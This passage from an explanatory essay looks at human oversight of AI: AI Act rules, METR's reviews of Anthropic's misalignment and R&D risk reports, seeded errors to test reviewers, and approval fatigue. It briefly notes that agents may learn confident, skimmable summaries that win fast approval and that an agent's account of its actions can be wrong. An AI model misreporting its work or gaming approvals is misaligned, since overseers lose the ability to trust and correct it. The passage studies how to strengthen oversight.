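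The AI Act requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on camera. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. Each can therefore block the action, which makes sense when a false match could do serious harm. The rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border control or asylum uses if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

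### Inspectors acting for the overseer

An organisation can ask someone with inspection access to examine the system for its overseers, but it then depends on what the inspector could see. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's reports on whether its Claude models could cause a catastrophe. METR's staff have far more technical expertise than a hospital would have, yet they have often lacked the evidence they needed.

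In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because its own later tests had shown that the model lacked key abilities, but it found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. One problem was that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one, an error that a reader with only the summary would have had little chance of noticing.

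METR's next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was published in October. It covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication, but did neither.

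Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and not because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside reader could therefore have read everything Anthropic published and still trusted the monitoring too much.

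METR had much fuller access for its next assessment, but readers could not see most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic redacted it from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained unsure what to make of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the July models' catastrophic risks were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

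A dosing system is much easier to assess than the chance of a catastrophe, because an inspector can run it on old cases with known outcomes. The hospital could do this too, and Dennstädt and colleagues recommend that it validate the system at its own site. If the system made no serious errors on 500 past patients who weren't in its training data, the hospital could rule out a serious error rate above about 0.6% for similar patients without examining the model's internals. The hospital should still find out from any outside inspector which version they tested, which patients they included and whether the vendor could remove anything from their report.

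### Planting errors to test reviewers

None of these measures shows how many errors the overseers catch. An organisation can find out by planting known mistakes, often called seeded errors, in the work they review. Airports have done something similar for years with threat image projection, in which software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The software then tells the screener that the object was a test, whether or not they spotted it. This measures how many threats each screener catches and gives them practice with objects they almost never see.

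Screeners need the practice because people miss rare things more often. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 by having volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar effect among radiologists in 2013. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists missed 12% when they read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half showed cancer.

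In most experiments on AI advice, the AI is wrong in 20 to 50% of cases. If the rarity effect carries over from searching images to reviewing AI outputs, those experiments overstate how well people would catch the errors of a system that is wrong once in 100 cases. The effect may not be equally large for checking doses, though, because a pharmacist can compare a number with a chart instead of scanning a picture.

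Planting errors makes errors less rare, so reviewers should miss fewer of the real ones. Researchers attribute much of the effect of rarity to people requiring more evidence before they report a target, rather than to people being less able to see it. Planted errors could therefore lead a pharmacist to override more right doses as well as more wrong ones, so the hospital has to measure both rates.

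An organisation also needs more planted errors than it might expect. If a pharmacist catches 12 out of 20, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 39% to 78%, so the pharmacist might miss most errors or catch more than three-quarters of them. A colleague who caught 16 out of 20 would look much better, but the difference could easily be chance. Even if the pharmacist caught 60 out of 100, the interval would run from about 50% to 69%.

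A pharmacist who reviews ten doses a week, with an error planted in one in 20, would see 20 planted errors in 40 weeks. Combining the results of 20 pharmacists would give the hospital a much better estimate for the department. That is probably the better use of the method, because one person's results are too imprecise for a fair appraisal.

A planted error may also be easier to catch than a real one. Somebody has to think of it, so it will tend to be the kind of mistake that people already know about. If that person changes only the dose, from 750 to 1,500 milligrams, the written reasons may no longer fit the number, whereas a language model that makes a real mistake often writes a convincing justification for it. Real errors also tend to occur in cases that people find hard, as they did when tutors judged praise.

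The hospital could reduce this problem by reusing mistakes the system really made, together with the original explanations. But it can reuse only the mistakes somebody found, which leaves out the ones that got past everyone and that the hospital most needs to know about. A high catch rate on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that reviewers catch real ones, while a low rate is good evidence of a problem.

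Testing reviewers with planted errors has risks. A gun projected onto a baggage scan is only an image, but a wrong dose planted to test a pharmacist could reach a patient unless the software reliably withdraws it after the pharmacist accepts it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends planted errors but warns that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to score well rather than to review carefully. It suggests responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining.

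### Approving what an agent does

Mitchell and colleagues think today's AI agents damage the abilities their overseers need. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. People who use agents also have to oversee them while pursuing their own goals. They get frequent approval requests and more intermediate steps than they can read, and many stop paying close attention to what they approve.

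They add that quick approvals could create a feedback loop. If a developer treats them as a sign of success and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Reviewers would then approve even faster. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that reviewers caught fewer wrong answers after a model was trained on human approval.

Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of experienced software developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The developers became distant from the code and had trouble fixing even simple problems. In the trivia tournaments that Gor and colleagues studied, people who muted an agent usually did so later than they should have.

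The claim that overseeing agents erodes skill is less well supported. The paper is a position paper and reports no new experiment. It relies on people's accounts of their own work, studies of chatbots and older research on automation. A stronger test would have some professionals approve an agent's actions for several months, then compare their unaided skill and the share of errors they catch with those of colleagues who kept doing the work themselves.

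An organisation could try some of the remedies without that evidence because they require few resources. A hospital could have pharmacists regularly calculate doses without the AI and move them between assisted and unassisted work. It could also make sure that whoever gives an approval doesn't benefit from giving it quickly. And it could compare the agent's summaries with the raw record of what it did, because an agent's account of its actions can be wrong.

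An organisation may also do better to require fewer approvals. Suppose a dosing agent orders a blood test, changes an infusion and books the next check for each of 40 patients. If a pharmacist has an hour to review all of these actions, each action gets 30 seconds. If the hospital lets the agent order tests and book checks within fixed limits without approval, the pharmacist has 90 seconds for each infusion change, the action most likely to do harm.

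### Whether to keep the reviewer at all

Because human review is weak, the legal scholar Nicholson Price argues for evaluating medical AI on whether it works with minimal oversight from clinicians, and then spot-checking it in use. A system that is safe only if a doctor catches its mistakes would fail this evaluation.

Much of the experimental evidence supports him. When the AI was better than people at a task, adding a person usually made the results worse. Laux notes that aviation has increasingly limited manual control for safety, and that some aircraft can override the pilot. In 2023, the European Parliament wanted the AI Act to include an instruction that overseers not interfere where this would increase risks or worsen the system's performance, but Article 14 doesn't contain one.

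One objection is that tests before use can't anticipate every failure. Suppose an update makes a prescription system renew a dangerous drug for 1% of patients, and the system handles 1,000 renewals a month. A spot check of 5% has only a 40% chance of including any of the ten bad renewals, and if the check happens after the renewal, the patient may already have the drug. A reviewer who sees every case and catches half the errors would stop five of the ten before they reached patients.

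But if that reviewer also overrides 10% of right answers, they will block 99 good renewals in the same month. Reviewing every case is worthwhile only if a dangerous renewal does at least about 20 times as much harm as a needless refusal. That is probably true of a drug that could kill. For a skin cream, a hospital would do better to spend the reviewer's time on larger samples and faster investigation of complaints.

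Another objection is that a patient who was harmed should be able to find out why and hold somebody responsible. Naming a clinician meets this objection only if the clinician had a real chance of preventing the harm. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to stop, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

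A pharmacist with 40 orders to approve, no error records and no time to check is close to this position. Removing the approval step could make accountability clearer if the hospital or the vendor then had to answer for the system's errors. If neither accepts that responsibility, removing the step leaves the patient with nobody to hold to account, although keeping it would only lead the patient to blame the pharmacist wrongly.

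The AI Act may leave room for something like Price's arrangement. It requires overseers to be able to disregard or reverse any output of a high-risk system, but outside biometric identification, Article 14 doesn't expressly require a person to approve each output. Under the Act, oversight should also be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. A hospital could use this flexibility to review each output involving a dangerous drug and only sample the rest.
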